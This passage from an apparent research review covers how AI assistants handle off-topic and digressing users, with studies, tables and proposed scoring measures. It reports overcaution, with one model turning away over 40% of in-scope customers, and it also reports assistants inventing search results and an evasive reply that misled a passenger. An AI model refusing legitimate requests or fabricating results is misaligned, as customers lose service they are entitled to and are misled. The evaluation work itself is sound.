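The reminder raised Llama's score by 41 points and barely affected legitimate customers, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite turn away more than 40% of them. An operator who adds such a reminder should therefore retest in-scope questions as well as off-topic ones.

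Both additions also make the model begin with "Yes" or "No", which suits an exam question but not a message that combines a booking with a tangent.

The length of the standing instructions also affected how often Llama 3.3 70B refused plain off-topic questions. It refused 18 per cent with only the opening section, 85 per cent with six of the eight sections, and 71 per cent with all eight.

Lei and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 separate questions, half of them off-topic and paired with a fixed refusal. Both models' scores fell, Gemma 3 27B's from 63.8 to 58.2 and Qwen-3 4B's from 50.9 to 8.9. Sreedhar and colleagues had much better results with a fixed refusal, perhaps partly because they trained on whole conversations.

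### Customers who digress while booking

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that search and make bookings by calling other software. GPT-4.1 mini simulated the customers. The researchers used 89 scenarios from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about visiting Cambridge, and 157 from τ-bench, which covers airlines and online shops. They ran each scenario four times and counted a run as successful only if the final records exactly matched the correct ones.

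Some simulated customers cooperated, while others kept adding remarks and questions unrelated to the task. For example, one asked for a hotel called Cityroomz and, in the same message, asked about the highest recorded score in golf.

| Model | MultiWOZ, cooperative | MultiWOZ, digressing | τ-bench, cooperative | τ-bench, digressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.7% | 89.3% | 45.5% | 39.5% |
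| GPT-4.1 nano | 23.6% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.8% | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 48.3% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 49.4% | 21.8% | 14.7% |

Shim and colleagues report that success rates fell by an average of 29.1 per cent when customers digressed. This drop is relative to each model's success rate with cooperative customers. In percentage points, the average drop is 10.7. The relative figure gives a lot of weight to weak models such as GPT-4.1 nano, whose success rate was already low and fell by more than half.

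Digressions still hurt the assistants' performance more than the other awkward customer behaviour in the study, which included losing patience, sending unfinished messages and asking for services that didn't exist. Assistants often failed to make a booking. On MultiWOZ, Qwen3 235B missed 189 bookings with digressing customers and 59 with cooperative ones. It also invented search results about three times as often when customers digressed.

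Part of the drop comes from how the simulated customers are designed. After each reply, another model checks whether the assistant responded to the tangent. If it didn't, the customer complains, sometimes instead of sending the message that would have moved the booking forward. The assistant has only 30 steps to finish, so complaints can use up steps it needs. GPT-4.1 nano drew the most complaints and ran out of steps in 44 per cent of MultiWOZ conversations with digressing customers, compared with 15 per cent with cooperative ones.

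Real customers sometimes complain when an assistant ignores them, but probably not this reliably. The check is also a poor measure of whether a reply was considerate. It counts any apology as a response to the tangent, and it can penalise an open refusal. For example, the golf enthusiast complains that the question "went completely unanswered" after the assistant says it doesn't have access to golf records.

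Two further results suggest how much the test's design matters. When Shim and colleagues gave two of the weaker models 50 steps on MultiWOZ, the gap between cooperative and digressing customers shrank by about a third. They also ran a version without complaints on MINT, a set of problem-solving tasks, and digressions lowered success by only about 3 percentage points on average. MINT differs from booking in other ways, so a clean comparison would repeat the booking tests without complaints.

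Shim and colleagues made a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, better at handling digressions by including awkward customers in its training data. When they trained it on 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations with only cooperative customers, it succeeded 91.6 per cent of the time with cooperative customers and 83.1 per cent with digressing ones. When they used the same number of conversations but put awkward customers in 60 per cent of them, including about 200 with digressing customers, the rates rose to 93.5 and 87.4 per cent. The training and the test used the same kind of simulated customer, so some of the gain may not carry over to real people.

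### When the assistant changes the subject

An assistant can also go off topic unprompted, for instance by answering a question about seats with a paragraph on the history of aviation. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) included a test for this. The researchers took developers' published rules, generated 20 prompts for each rule, and had models judge whether the replies complied. For Google, they used 23 rules written for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, including one to stay on topic.

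The study covered 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. When each company's own model was the judge, Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's rules 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's followed OpenAI's rules 76 per cent and Google's followed the Sparrow rules 64 per cent. These averages cover every rule in three different sets, so they don't show which company's models are best at staying on topic.

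A single prompt also gives a model little chance to drift off topic. In the original Sparrow study, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), people held whole conversations with the chatbot and tried to get it to break a particular rule. That would be a better way to test whether an airline's assistant keeps to the booking after ten messages.

Ahmed and colleagues also found that a rule can favour curt refusals. Under the version of OpenAI's Model Spec they used, most refusals should be a single sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. When asked to write a fraudulent message to a named person, GPT-4.1 replied, "Sorry, I can't assist with that request", and passed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave long, disapproving refusals and failed. Failing a refusal that lectures the user seems fair, but a strict judge might also fail one that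 used a second sentence to refer a worried passenger to the ward's pharmacist.

### What a refusal count leaves out

In *OffTopicEval*, the hotel assistant's instructions are to answer everything outside its scope with the same apology, saying it "can only assist with searching, comparing, and reserving travel accommodations". An assistant that rigidly gave this reply to every off-topic message would get full marks. Zheng and colleagues' user ratings do distinguish between kinds of refusal, but the users preferred replies that hid the refusal.

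Some work from 2026 sets a higher standard for the reply. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. Its designers let greetings through the topic filter and configured the assistant to say when its documents don't cover a question and refer the user to another resource or a person. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates conversations for testing models that act as judges, includes cases where a user has set a limit on what to discuss. If a later question conflicts with that limit, the assistant should point out the conflict and ask what to do.

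Operators can write similar standards for their own tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends testing specifically for out-of-scope advice, such as a diagnosis from an assistant that should only explain how a clinical research program works. The advice counts as a failure even if it is correct. An airline could include the warfarin question for the same reason.

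### Measures from the user's next message

A reply can meet all these standards and still leave the user confused. An operator could apply the next-turn rule and measure four things from the user's next message. No published study appears to have measured all four together on tangents.

| Measure | When to count it | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent acknowledged | The reply responds to what the user said, and the user doesn't treat it as ignored | All tangents |
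| Tangent raised again | The user repeats or rephrases it because the reply didn't deal with it | All tangents |
| Task resumed | The user makes the next decision or supplies the next detail the task needs | Tangents that came before the task was finished |
| Refusal recognised | The user shows that they know the question is still open | Questions the assistant didn't answer |

"Questions the assistant didn't answer" includes evasions, since otherwise an assistant could improve its score by never refusing openly.

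Some messages, such as a bare "OK", are ambiguous, so coders should be able to mark a case as unclear. They should separately count users who leave without replying. Raising a tangent again isn't always a bad sign. A passenger who writes "Thanks, he's actually a bit better today" is accepting the assistant's sympathy, so coders shouldn't count the message as a repeat.

Two people should score each conversation independently, and the operator should check how often they agree. In *SpecEval*, three people labelled 60 replies as compliant or not, and their agreement ranged from slightly below chance to a kappa of 0.23. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low figures to most replies being compliant, since kappa can then be low even when raters mostly agree. Scores for whether users recognise a refusal could have the same problem if nearly all users do.

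The operator should use real customers, because simulated ones would mostly reflect their designers' rules, and assign them at random to the two versions of the assistant. The operator would need about 200 tasks interrupted by a tangent for each version to distinguish a resumption rate of 80 per cent from one of 90 per cent by the usual statistical standards.

### Scoring two replies about warfarin

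Suppose the airline passenger asks whether warfarin is safe at their father's age, and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry, I can only help with flights." The passenger writes, "I know, but he's 84 and they've only just started him on it. Should I be worried?"

In a more considerate version, the assistant replies, "I can't tell you whether warfarin is safe for your dad, but the pharmacist on his ward can check it against his other medicines. For Thursday, would you like the 9.40 or the 15.15?" The passenger writes, "OK, I'll ring them. The 9.40, please."

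| Measure | Curt reply | Considerate reply |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic question refused | Yes | Yes |
| Tangent acknowledged | No, the reply doesn't mention the father or the medicine | Yes, and the passenger accepts the suggestion |
| Tangent raised again | Yes, "Should I be worried?" | No |
| Task resumed | No | Yes, the passenger chooses a flight |
| Refusal recognised | Yes, "I know, but" | Yes, the passenger will ring the ward |

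The two replies score the same on a refusal count. Both would probably pass Shim and colleagues' check too, because the curt one contains an apology. Based on the passenger's next message, their scores differ on three of the four new measures. The passenger's messages are invented, so they illustrate the scoring but can't show how often real passengers would react this way. Someone in a hurry might answer the curt reply with "Fine, the 9.40 then."

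The operator shouldn't add the four measures into one score. If the assistant had given the evasive "in good hands" reply and the passenger had answered, "That's a relief. The 9.40, please", the conversation would do well on the first three measures and fail only the last. Its total would be higher than that of the curt refusal, even though the assistant's reply misled the passenger. The operator should read every conversation in which a user took an unanswered medical question as answered, however few there are.
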